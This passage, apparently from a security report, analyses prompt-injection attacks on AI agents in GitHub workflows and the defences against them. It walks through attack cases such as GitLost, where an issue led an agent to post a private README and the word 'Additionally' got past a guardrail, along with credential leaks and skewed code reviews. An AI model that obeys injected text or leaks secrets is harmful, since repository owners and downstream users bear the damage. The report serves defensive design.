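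The improvement is large but has not been steady. Anthropic places Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety, although Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Comparisons between system cards are also unreliable. Opus 4.8 did worse on coding than Opus 4.6, but this may be due as much to a harder test as to a weaker model. All these models are older than the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026.

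TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat seldom worked against GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An agent that reads issues filed by strangers faces attacks of the second kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to prompt-injection tests.

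Attacks have also succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor. The benchmark generates attacks from real incidents and sets them in long office tasks. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark includes successful attacks on the model. That could mean that Gemini 4 resists most attacks well, or that other benchmarks have become too easy.

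### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, and then another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the attempts before it. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The first two rates below are the highest and lowest from Gray Swan's competition.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
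|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. A program could easily write that many issues, though it would be a lot for one person to write by hand.

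The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are neither. For Opus 4.6, with a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would reach 78.6 per cent after about eight attempts, but they needed 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, so attacks succeeded early in the easy ones and kept failing in the rest.

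Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, they should have beaten about 30 scenarios, but they beat 13. The comparison is rough because they did not spread their attempts evenly, but it again suggests that the model was close to safe in some scenarios and fairly weak in others.

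An average rate can therefore mislead a maintainer in either direction. If half of all workflows resist every attack and the other half fail 1 per cent of the time, the average is 0.5 per cent, and the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts against each would break 99.3 per cent of workflows. They would actually break about half. But a maintainer with a weak workflow would be almost certain to have it broken, and could not tell from the average which kind they had.

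Attempts also depend on one another in other ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, which makes their attacks adaptive, and they can reuse attacks that succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent also worked on each of the other models. An attacker can test attacks privately on a copy of the workflow and send the real project only a text that worked there. The project's owner would then see one or two malicious issues instead of hundreds.

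An attacker who doesn't care which project they break into can also send the same text to many of them. If the attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of working on each of 1,000 similar workflows, it will break into five on average. The attempts don't need to be independent, because expected numbers add up either way.

### Whether lower rates still reduce harm

Most attackers have limited time, and a lower success rate means they need more attempts for each success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average. For agents that use a graphical interface, the success rate fell from 17.8 per cent with Opus 4.6 to 0.43 per cent with Mythos Preview, which raises the average from about 6 attempts to about 233. Each extra attempt on a live project is another chance for somebody to notice the attack, block the account or change the workflow.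 Detectors that a determined attacker can beat are useful for the same reason, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited layer against unsophisticated attacks.

As a rough estimate, an attack is profitable when *pV* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of the stolen credential, and *c* is the cost of each attempt. If an attempt costs one dollar, the credential has to be worth more than about $6 at the higher success rate and more than about $233 at the lower one. Many attackers would then look for an easier way in, such as the stolen GitHub accounts used in the November 2026 campaign.

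The same calculation is less reassuring for a project like Cline. A token that can publish software to millions of people is worth far more than $233 to a criminal, so a fortyfold drop in the success rate may not change the decision to attack. Attempts are also getting cheaper, since a model can now write and test them. Better training therefore helps maintainers whose agents hold little of value more than it helps those with powerful credentials, who have more to lose and face more patient attackers.

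## How can an agent be designed so that outside text cannot choose its actions?

A project like Cline needs protection that still works when the model follows a stranger's instructions, because an attacker who wants a publishing token can keep trying. Several research groups assume that outside text will sometimes mislead the model, so they have designed agents in which ordinary software limits in advance which actions that text can affect.

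*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action. The rule covers the agent's replies as well as its tool calls, since a reply can leak data through a link or mislead another agent that reads it later. The team thinks a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models. They describe six patterns for agents with narrower jobs, each of which gives up some flexibility.

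### Fixed menus and advance plans

The most restrictive pattern is a fixed menu of actions. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or point them to the page for changing a password. The model matches the customer's message to an item on the menu. Ordinary software then carries out the action and sends the result straight to the customer, so instructions hidden in an order record never reach the model.

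The customer's message still reaches the model, and an injection there could make the model choose the wrong item, so the menu should contain only actions that anyone who can write to the chatbot is allowed to trigger. Developers also have to think of every action in advance. In the team's example of an assistant that searches a computer's files, limiting the model to a menu of ready-made commands would remove most of the benefit of using a language model.

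An agent can handle more varied requests if it writes its own plan before it reads any outside text. Suppose a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss. The agent commits to two tool calls, one that reads the calendar and one that sends an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

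How much protection this gives depends on the tools in the plan. If the file assistant commits to one command that searches for files and another that moves them, a malicious file could still lead it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive without changing the planned sequence of commands.

Another pattern gives each piece of outside text to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices could have an isolated model check each file and answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file could cause that file to be included, but they cannot affect the answer about any other file. An attacker could achieve the same result with a convincing fake invoice.

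### Willison's pair of models

In 2023 Willison proposed a more general arrangement with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, sits between them, calls the tools and passes data around.

If the privileged model needs an email address from a web page, it sends the orchestrator a request to have the quarantined model find one. The orchestrator stores the answer in a variable and passes only the variable's name to the privileged model. The privileged model can then request an email to the address in that variable. The orchestrator fills in the address when it makes the call, so no words from the page enter the privileged model's prompt.

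This prevents instructions on the page from controlling the privileged model, but the page can still supply the attacker's address, and the orchestrator has no basis for rejecting it.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses that weakness by recording where each value came from. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, calls its system CaMeL. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request like this:

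1. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. The interpreter is ordinary software and contains no model.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a quarantined model, which must answer in the format the program specified. The model can also signal that the notes lack the information, but it cannot explain what is missing, because the explanation could carry an injection to the privileged model.
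4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the call's arguments against a policy, a small piece of code that somebody has written for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

When the program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

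sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A value computed from two inputs has the sources of both, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. An email policy might then let the agent send a document *d* to a recipient *r* only if *r* ∈ readers(*d*).

Someone with access to the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. The program would still run as written, and with only Willison's pair of models, the attacker would receive the document. In CaMeL, the policy would stop the email because the new recipient is not one of the document's permitted readers.

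CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the program, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing that text. Outside text may affect which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the privileged model has already written. CaMeL also guarantees that it will block any tool call whose arguments have labels that break the policy. These guarantees depend on a trustworthy request, a correct interpreter, accurate labels on the data that tools return, and a policy that forbids the right things.

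When a program fails, the privileged model needs to see the error message to write a corrected program. To keep the two models apart, the interpreter first removes any part of the message that came from untrusted data.

A program can also reveal data without copying it. If it sends a message only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who receives the message learns that the file contains that word. To limit this, CaMeL has a strict mode that adds the condition's label to the values inside the branch. Data can still leak indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. The paper excludes attacks that change only what the user reads, such as those that produce a false summary of an email.

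### FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers present FIDES, which applies similar labels to an agent that decides one step at a time. Information-flow control is an older security method in which software labels data and restricts where it may go. It resembles the taint analysis that scanners apply to workflow files, but it follows the data while the program runs and can stop an action.

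Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. In the simplest version, confidentiality is either public or secret. The labels have an order, written trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. For a value *z* that depends on *x* and *y*, FIDES takes the more cautious label of each kind:

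label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

For example, an answer based on a secret file from the owner and a public comment from a stranger is both secret and untrusted.

The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has labels too. At the start it contains only the user's request and is trusted. FIDES then repeats these steps:

1. The model chooses a tool call.
2. FIDES checks the call against the policies, using the labels of the arguments and of the context in which the model chose the call.
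3. If the call is allowed, the tool runs and FIDES labels the result.
4. If adding the result to the context would make the context untrusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
5. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or open it. If it opens the variable, the context takes on the variable's labels.

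One policy allows consequential actions, such as sending money, only when the agent's context is trusted. Another allows data to be sent only to recipients who are permitted to read it. Under the first policy, an agent that opens an issue written by a stranger can still read and summarise, but it can no longer take consequential actions because its context now contains untrusted text.

The model chooses every action covered by the integrity guarantee without having read untrusted text. As in CaMeL, an untrusted value can still fill an argument if the policy permits it. The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent passes to a tool, but an observer may still learn something from seeing that the agent made a call. Both guarantees require correct labels and policies, but they do not require the model to recognise an attack.

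CaMeL has to plan the whole task in advance as one program, whereas FIDES can choose its next step after seeing earlier results, as long as those results are trusted. FIDES is therefore closer to how most agents already work.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams tested their designs on AgentDojo, the suite of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues later used to attack other defences. The first version of the CaMeL paper, in March 2025, reported that the system completed 67 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in force. A revised version that June raised this to 77 per cent, about a twelfth fewer tasks than the 84 per cent an undefended agent completed. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

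The Microsoft team found that an agent could complete a wider range of tasks under FIDES's policies when untrusted results were stored in variables. Without the variables, the first untrusted result would make the whole context untrusted, and the policies would block most later actions.

If a policy forbids a call, an attack has zero probability of causing it, however often the attacker tries, so the security results are not directly comparable to the success rates of trained models. An attacker has to find a call that the policy permits, or a mistake in the policy, the labels or the software.

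The utility results probably overstate how useful both designs are, because AgentDojo puts the whole task in the user's prompt. An agent can then plan without reading the outside text, which is much harder when a maintainer only asks it to fix a reported bug.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to agents that operate a graphical interface, where each click normally depends on what is on the screen. The planner writes out all the branches it expects to need before anything reads the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' performance. The team also found that an attacker could alter the screen to send the agent down a branch that the plan allowed but the user did not want.

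### A redesigned issue labeller

Labelling an issue needs far less machinery than this, because the steps are always the same. The maintainers can write the plan themselves as an ordinary workflow, and use a model only to choose the label. Two jobs on separate machines are enough:

| Job | Input | Credentials | Permitted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The issue's title and body, and the list of labels | None | One label, or no label |
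| Apply | The first job's answer, and the issue number from GitHub's event record | A GITHUB_TOKEN that can write to issues | One listed label on that issue |

The model in the first job has no shell, no web access and no way to call GitHub. Running it requires a provider's key, which a proxy on another machine adds to the model's requests. The job's token has no permissions.

The second job contains no model. Its script comes from the project's main branch, and it receives the answer through an environment variable. It uses no files or cache entries from the first job, which closes the routes that attackers used at OpenAI and Cline. If *L* is the list of labels, *a* the model's answer and *n* the number of the issue that started the workflow, the script may do only one thing:

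if *a* ∈ *L*, attach *a* to issue *n*

It discards every other answer. The model never supplies *n*, so a stranger cannot relabel somebody else's issue, as one could in Google's scheduled workflow. Each issue also gets its own model call, so one stranger's text cannot affect the label on another person's issue.

A stranger can still use an injection to get an issue mislabeled. For example, a serious security bug could be filed under "documentation", where nobody looks at it for weeks. But the stranger could probably get the same result on their own issue by describing the bug misleadingly, so the injection gains them little there. The list of allowed labels must leave out any label that records a maintainer's approval or that another workflow treats as permission to act. A stranger can also run up the owner's bill by opening many issues, so the maintainers would need to set a spending limit.

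The reading job must hold no secrets, even though it can return only a label. With 24 labels and the option of no label, each answer can carry log<sub>2</sub> 25, or about 4.6 bits. A key of 100 random characters, each from a set of 64, contains 600 bits. If an agent in the reading job could read such a key, a stranger could in principle extract it through the labels on 130 issues, much as Meged's attack used download counters. A check on the answer's format would not detect the leak.

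### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows offers a ready-made version of this separation. A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in plain language in a Markdown file, with settings for triggers, permissions and tools at the top. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the service left public preview on 28 October 2026.

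GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse even the channels it is allowed to use. In an ordinary workflow, the agent shares the runner with everything else. Agentic Workflows instead run it in its own restricted container, whose internet traffic passes through a firewall.

The agent's container holds neither the model provider's key nor the GitHub token. One proxy adds the key to the agent's requests to its model. A separate gateway holds the credentials for the tools the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol. Coding agents also need compilers and other programs from the runner, so the agent gets a read-only view of the runner's files, with selected folders hidden behind empty ones. GitHub presents this as a compromise, because duplicating those programs inside the container would have required opening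 the firewall to more sites.

By default, the agent can read from GitHub but not write to it. If it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a proposal that the system holds until the agent has finished. Software then checks each proposal in three ways:

- It rejects kinds of change that the workflow's author did not permit, and any beyond a set number, such as three pull requests per run.
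- It moderates the content, for example by removing web addresses.
- It removes anything it recognises as a secret.

A model also looks for signs of an attack. In GitHub's slides, this check runs in a separate job with no permissions, and then another job with permission to write to issues posts the comment. An attacker might fool the detecting model too, but the limits on the kind and number of changes do not depend on it. An author can also require a person to approve the changes before the writing job runs. Rojas reports a default spending cap of $10 per run, which limits how much an attacker can make the owner pay for each run, though a stranger might still start many runs.

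This is a much safer starting point than the usual approach of running a coding agent's command-line program directly in a workflow, a comparison GitHub itself makes. But it gives a weaker guarantee than the redesigned labeller. The agent has tools and reads outside text in the same context, so a stranger can still influence what it looks up and what it proposes to write. If the author permits comments, the checks limit how many the agent can post and remove some kinds of content, but the agent can write the rest of each comment freely.

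The protection also depends on the settings each workflow author chooses. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection does not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real labelling workflow that declares permission to write to issues. It runs when somebody assigns an issue, and has the agent add two labels if the assignee is Copilot and the issue already has a particular label. One of the new labels marks the issue as accepted for work.

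The settings limit the agent to three labels but do not specify which ones it may add. The two permitted labels are named only in the instructions, which an injection could override. This workflow arguably needs no model, because every condition concerns the assignee or the existing labels. A short script could apply the same rule without reading any outside text.

Khelifi and colleagues studied 1,248 of these Markdown files from 276 repositories and classified the instructions in a sample. Only 9.4 per cent of the classified files contained any instruction to the agent about prompt injection. The settings matter more than the instructions as a defence here, so the low figure is not alarming by itself. The team did not use the settings when it classified the instructions.

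### GitLost

The GitLost attack led an agent to publish a private README without defeating credential isolation or the limits on writing. Levi, who found the attack at Noma Security, set up a workflow that ran whenever somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

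Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a comment on the public issue. GitHub's guardrails stopped some versions of the request but failed once Levi added the word "Additionally", which apparently led the model to reword its answer instead of refusing. He ran the attack on Noma's own test repositories and found that it also worked with other triggers.

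This comment could have passed every check on the agent's output. The author had permitted comments, one comment was within the limit, and a README contains no secret that a filter would recognise. The agent also didn't need a credential, because the gateway fetched the file for it.

The design had left one condition open, which was a rule about where private data may go. FIDES and CaMeL both have such a rule. If readers(*d*) is the set of people who may read some data *d*, and *R* is the audience for a comment, an agent may include the data only if:

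*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

Anyone can read a public comment, but only members of the organisation could read the private README. A system that blocked data from reaching people who weren't allowed to read it would have stopped the comment, however Levi had worded the issue. The system would also have had to keep the label recording who could read the data when the agent quoted or summarised it.

GitHub knew this part was missing. In March 2026, four months before the disclosure, it wrote that in the coming months it would add controls based on whether a repository was public or private and on the role of the text's author. When the public preview began in June, GitHub (2026) described an "integrity filter" for the content agents read, but mentioned no rule to keep private data out of public comments.

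Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* had already described almost the same attack in May 2025. An issue in a public repository contained instructions for an agent to read the README files of all its author's repositories, and the agent then disclosed private information through GitHub's own tool server. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers who found that flaw, later co-wrote the paper on design patterns.

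Noma told GitHub about the GitLost flaw before publishing. Levi and his colleagues proposed a warning to teams in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when the first news reports appeared, and it did not answer questions from The Register. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* says that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma considers the design flaw still open.

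The version GitHub released in October has "enclaves" meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. They appear to address the missing condition, but nobody has published a test of them against Levi's attack.

There is some disagreement about whether the flaw was in GitHub's design or in the workflow's settings. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording, and points out that GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions. In SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi says the danger comes from combining broad read access, input from the public and a built-in way to publish in one agent.

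Both explanations are factually correct, since the attack would have failed if the agent could read only its own repository. But a maintainer might reasonably have thought read-only access was harmless, because GitHub's main safeguards concern write access.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Noma's recommendations include giving agents the minimum permissions, restricting what they can post publicly, and isolating a user's text from the instructions before it reaches the model. Isolating the text is only as reliable as the model, for the same reasons that delimiters are unreliable.

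### False values and corrupted judgements

Outside text can still influence an agent whose actions are all fixed in advance, because the agent has to read the text to use it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that screens job applications by having an isolated model extract a few facts from each résumé. A hidden instruction in a résumé cannot make the assistant reject other candidates, but it can make the isolated model report a correctly formatted number of years of experience that is higher than the résumé supports.

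Similarly, the late comment in Jha's attack on Claude's action would be hard for these designs to catch, because it contained only the kind of value the maintainer had asked for. A policy could require the value to come from a trusted person, but someone would have to think of writing that rule beforehand.

Restricting an agent's output format limits what an attacker can make it say, but a single wrong answer can still do serious harm. Suppose an agent reviews pull requests and can return only "safe" or "unsafe". The attacker in GitInject's skewed reviews wanted just one such judgement, and a wrong "safe" could lead a maintainer to merge a backdoor. Wrong labels are tolerable because a maintainer can easily change them, but a project that automatically merges code on a model's verdict cannot tolerate a wrong one.

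### Policies and lost labels

Someone has to write the policies that limit what an agent may do. For an email tool, this means deciding who may receive which documents, and for a coding agent, which commands, files and sites are acceptable for each kind of task. Tightening a policy to block more attacks also interrupts more legitimate work. Many systems ask the user when the policy doesn't clearly allow or forbid an action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

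Labels can also disappear when an agent stores text and reads it back later. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and copies it into a report three days later. FIDES's labels last only while the agent is running, so by then nothing marks the forecast as confidential.

Cai and colleagues built a tool that examines an agent's records after a run and traces which outside text influenced which action. On their benchmark of 400 scenarios, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because they scored it on detecting past flows when it was built to block actions, and because the benchmark contains the kinds of flow the new tool was designed to find. Stored text is still a real problem, and a harness could reduce it by saving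 the labels along with the text.

GitHub workflows often store text this way. Khelifi and colleagues describe three agents that maintain Microsoft's .NET runtime. One investigates failed tests and files issues, another reads those issues and attempts repairs, and a third assesses the results and proposes changes to the other agents' instructions. If outside text got into a test failure, the first agent could repeat it in an issue under the project's own name. A filter based on the issue's author would then probably treat it as trusted. People review the proposed instruction changes before they take effect, so they have a chance to catch a stranger's influence.

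### Tasks that outside text has to steer

Tasks that depend on what the agent reads, such as fixing a reported bug, are difficult to fit into any of these designs. The agent has to read the report before it knows which files to change, so a program written beforehand, as in CaMeL, could do little more than fetch the report. FIDES could let the agent read the report, but its policies would then block the consequential actions that a repair might need.

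The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could think of for a software engineering agent uses a quarantined model to convert outside code and documentation into a formal description of the code's functions, with method names limited to 30 characters. The agent that writes code receives only this description. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

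A maintainer can instead let the report steer the agent but limit what the agent's work can affect. The agent could write its repair on a machine with no credentials or private data, and return it as a proposed change. The report's author would then have considerable influence over the proposal, but none over whether the project accepts it. The protection would depend on the reviewer reading the change as carefully as code from a stranger, even though it is submitted under the name of the project's own agent.

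## How much does it help to remove credentials, tools and callers?

Maintainers who can't redesign an agent can still reduce what an injection can reach by removing credentials, tools or network access, or by stopping strangers from starting the agent. None of these measures depends on how the model responds to outside text. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* advises maintainers to assume that an attacker who controls an agent's input will succeed in misleading it. The remaining aims are to let only trusted people supply what the agent reads (input control) and to limit the harm that a successful injection can do (its "blast radius").

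### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

A workflow can list the permissions that each job's GITHUB_TOKEN needs, and GitHub withholds the rest. If an agent that labels issues has a token that can only write to issues, a misled agent can't use it to push code. But the agent can still edit or close any issue in the repository, because the permission covers all issues, not just the one that started the run.

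For other keys, Microsoft recommends a separate one for each workflow and environment, with the fewest permissions the workflow needs. It also suggests alerts for unusual traffic or use from a new address. A separate key is just as easy to steal, but its owner can tell which workflow leaked it and revoke it without breaking the other workflows.

A short lifetime helps when the attacker has to retrieve the credential and use it later. GitHub cancels a GITHUB_TOKEN when its job ends, so a token posted in a public comment soon becomes useless. But an attack that runs inside the job can use the token immediately, and an attacker can turn brief access into permanent access. In the November 2026 campaign that used stolen GitHub accounts, the attackers' script used the cloud credentials it found to create long-lived Amazon keys. According to Help Net Security, it also changed an Amazon role to trust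 any Amazon account and added new sign-in credentials to Azure applications. Both of those changes keep working after the owner has replaced every stolen secret. A short-lived credential is therefore much safer if it can't create keys or change who has access.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's job

The setting `persist-credentials: false` stops GitHub's checkout action from leaving a token in a file. Later Git commands in the job have no token, so a job that pushes changes has to get a token some other way. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the setting for every repository that uses the action, whether or not it runs an agent.

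The setting doesn't affect the model provider's key, and it may not remove every copy of the GitHub token. The Gemini workflow in GitInject used the setting, but an attack through a configuration file recovered a GitHub token from the runner's temporary folder. Isbarov and colleagues do not explain how the token got there.

Some workflows sign in to a cloud service at run time instead of storing a key, but Wiz found that this can put a new secret on the runner. Google's sign-in action writes a credentials file into the working folder, and similar actions for Amazon, Azure and Docker create credential files too. Wiz tested a workflow that signed in to Google's cloud this way and used Gemini to sort issues. When Wiz submitted an issue asking for an inventory for a changelog, Gemini refused to post the result as a new issue but printed it, including the credentials, in the workflow's log. Wiz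 says that models are careful with GitHub's own secrets but may not treat these files as sensitive. It advises against putting these sign-in actions in the same workflow as an agent with wide access.

Separate jobs can hold different credentials, so one job can read outside text while another writes to the project, as in the redesigned labeller. GitLab's secrets storage, which became generally available in October, supports a similar separation (GitLab, 2026). A job receives a secret only if it declares that secret and meets the owner's conditions, such as running on a protected branch. GitLab puts the value in a temporary file and gives the job only the file's path, so child programs don't inherit the value through their environment.

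An agent with a file-reading tool in the same job could still open that file. GitLab claims only that a compromised job doesn't expose other jobs' secrets, just those it declared and had permission to read. Even when the work is split, a stranger still has some influence over the writing job, so that job has to check any answer it receives.

### Proxies that hold the key

A proxy on another machine can add the provider key to the agent's requests, so the key never reaches the agent's runner. Microsoft's file-reading attack on Claude would not have exposed the provider key with this setup.

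A misled agent can still use the key's authority by sending requests through the proxy. In GitLost, the agent never saw a GitHub token, but the gateway fetched a private file for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

A proxy therefore has to restrict requests as well as add the key. A labeller's proxy that holds a GitHub token could apply the same rule as the script in the redesigned labeller, and forward only requests that add a permitted label to the issue that started the run. For the model provider's key, the proxy could fix the destination and the model, and cap total spending. It has to check the destination especially carefully, as the flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed.

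These rules are easy to write for an agent that only applies labels, but a coding agent may need to search code, read issues, download packages and open pull requests. Each extra permission increases the harm the agent could do if misled.

### Limits on network destinations

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that the runners it hosts could connect to any address on the internet. GitHub (2024) had already let organisations place these runners inside their own private networks on Azure, where the organisation's firewall rules apply. Some companies that supply runners let customers restrict connections to a list of permitted destinations. Namespace's *Changelog #16* and Depot both describe filters that keep GitHub's services reachable by default, because a runner can't work without them.

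A short list of permitted sites blocks the simplest way to send data out. The attackers in the November campaign sent stolen secrets straight to two servers of their own, and such a list would have blocked those transfers. But it would not stop a misled agent from posting a key in an issue comment.

An attacker can also send data out through other permitted sites. Depot's rules allow Google's cloud storage, where anyone can rent space, including an attacker. Meged needed only a permitted site with public download counters. The list of permitted sites protects best when it is very short, as it can be for an agent that only has to reach its model.

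### Fewer tools

Injected text can't make an agent run a command if the agent has no shell. Wiz compared the default tools of four popular actions. GitHub's inference action could not write files, run a shell or push code. Claude's could write files, run Git commands and push, and Google's could do all of that and also open pull requests and fork repositories.

Removing a tool stops every attack that needs it, however the injected text is worded, but a misled agent can still misuse the tools that remain. An agent whose only tool posts comments can publish anything it has read. An agent that can write files but not run them could leave a harmful file for a later job to run.

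Some attacks need no tools, such as skewing a review or running up the owner's bill.

### Checks on callers

A caller check looks up who caused the event and starts the agent only for trusted people. The Claude and Codex actions require the caller to have write access by default. Google's action has no such check, so Wiz recommends adding a condition to the workflow that accepts comments only from the repository's owners, members and collaborators.

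This stops a stranger from starting the agent directly, but it doesn't prevent indirect triggering.

Attackers can also get past checks that identify callers by name. Claude's action let a workflow author list trusted bots, and Wiz found that an attacker could create a GitHub App with a listed name if nobody had taken that name. Many workflows trusted Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating packages, but an attacker could get Dependabot to act on the attacker's own pull request, and GitHub would then record Dependabot as the caller. After Wiz's report, OpenAI removed Dependabot from the trusted callers and added a setting for naming individual bots. Anthropic changed its documentation to explain that a permitted bot doesn't need write access.

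GitHub can also check callers before a workflow starts. Rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June let an administrator list the people, roles and bots that may trigger workflows, and the events that may start them. Someone who edits the workflow file can't remove these rules, because they are kept outside it. The rules can also stop people with write access from running workflows. A public labeller still has to accept events from strangers, so its maintainers can't use a caller rule to keep them out.

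### Human approval

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a run before any job starts, a control it introduced for first-time contributors in 2021. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reported that GitHub was also holding runs it found suspicious.

If the maintainer refuses to approve a run, the agent never starts, so the attacker can't steal a credential, skew a review or spend the owner's money. If the maintainer approves it, the agent faces the same attacks as it would without the check. The value of approval depends on whether the maintainer notices the attack, so Isbarov and colleagues treat it as a different kind of service and give it no score.

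A maintainer can also approve the agent's output, such as a proposed code change or a new release. This gives the maintainer something definite to check, but it comes too late to protect a key that the agent exposed while working.

The agent also must not be able to give the approval itself. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, explains that GitHub workflows could originally approve pull requests, which could satisfy a rule requiring approval before a merge. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but kept allowing such approvals by default so that existing workflows would keep working.

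### GitInject's countermeasure test

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these controls against nine of their attacks, all delivered through pull requests. They also measured how much each control impaired normal reviewing, using five ordinary tasks such as finding a vulnerability, spotting a gap in the tests and noticing out-of-date documentation.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What still worked |
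|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| No stored checkout credential | 6 | 5 | Four skewed reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the attack on the bill |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 | Four skewed reviews, the attack on the bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 | Two attacks through pull-request text, the attack on the bill |
| Those three controls combined | 2 | 4 | A skewed review through pull-request text, the attack on the bill |
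| Author filter | 0 | 4 | Nothing in this test |
| All four controls combined | 0 | 3 | Nothing in this test |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything, although the agent could no longer merge by itself |

Not storing the checkout credential was the only control with no measured drawback. It stopped the three attacks that relied on the stored token. Restricting tools also stopped the theft of the Gemini key, because that attack used a shell command, but the agent then failed an ordinary task that needed a shell.

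Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used configuration files, but it also hid genuine documentation changes. It would miss configuration in other formats, such as Gemini's TOML files or the custom Python and TypeScript tools that Claude's action supports. Isbarov and colleagues did not test attacks through files in those other formats.

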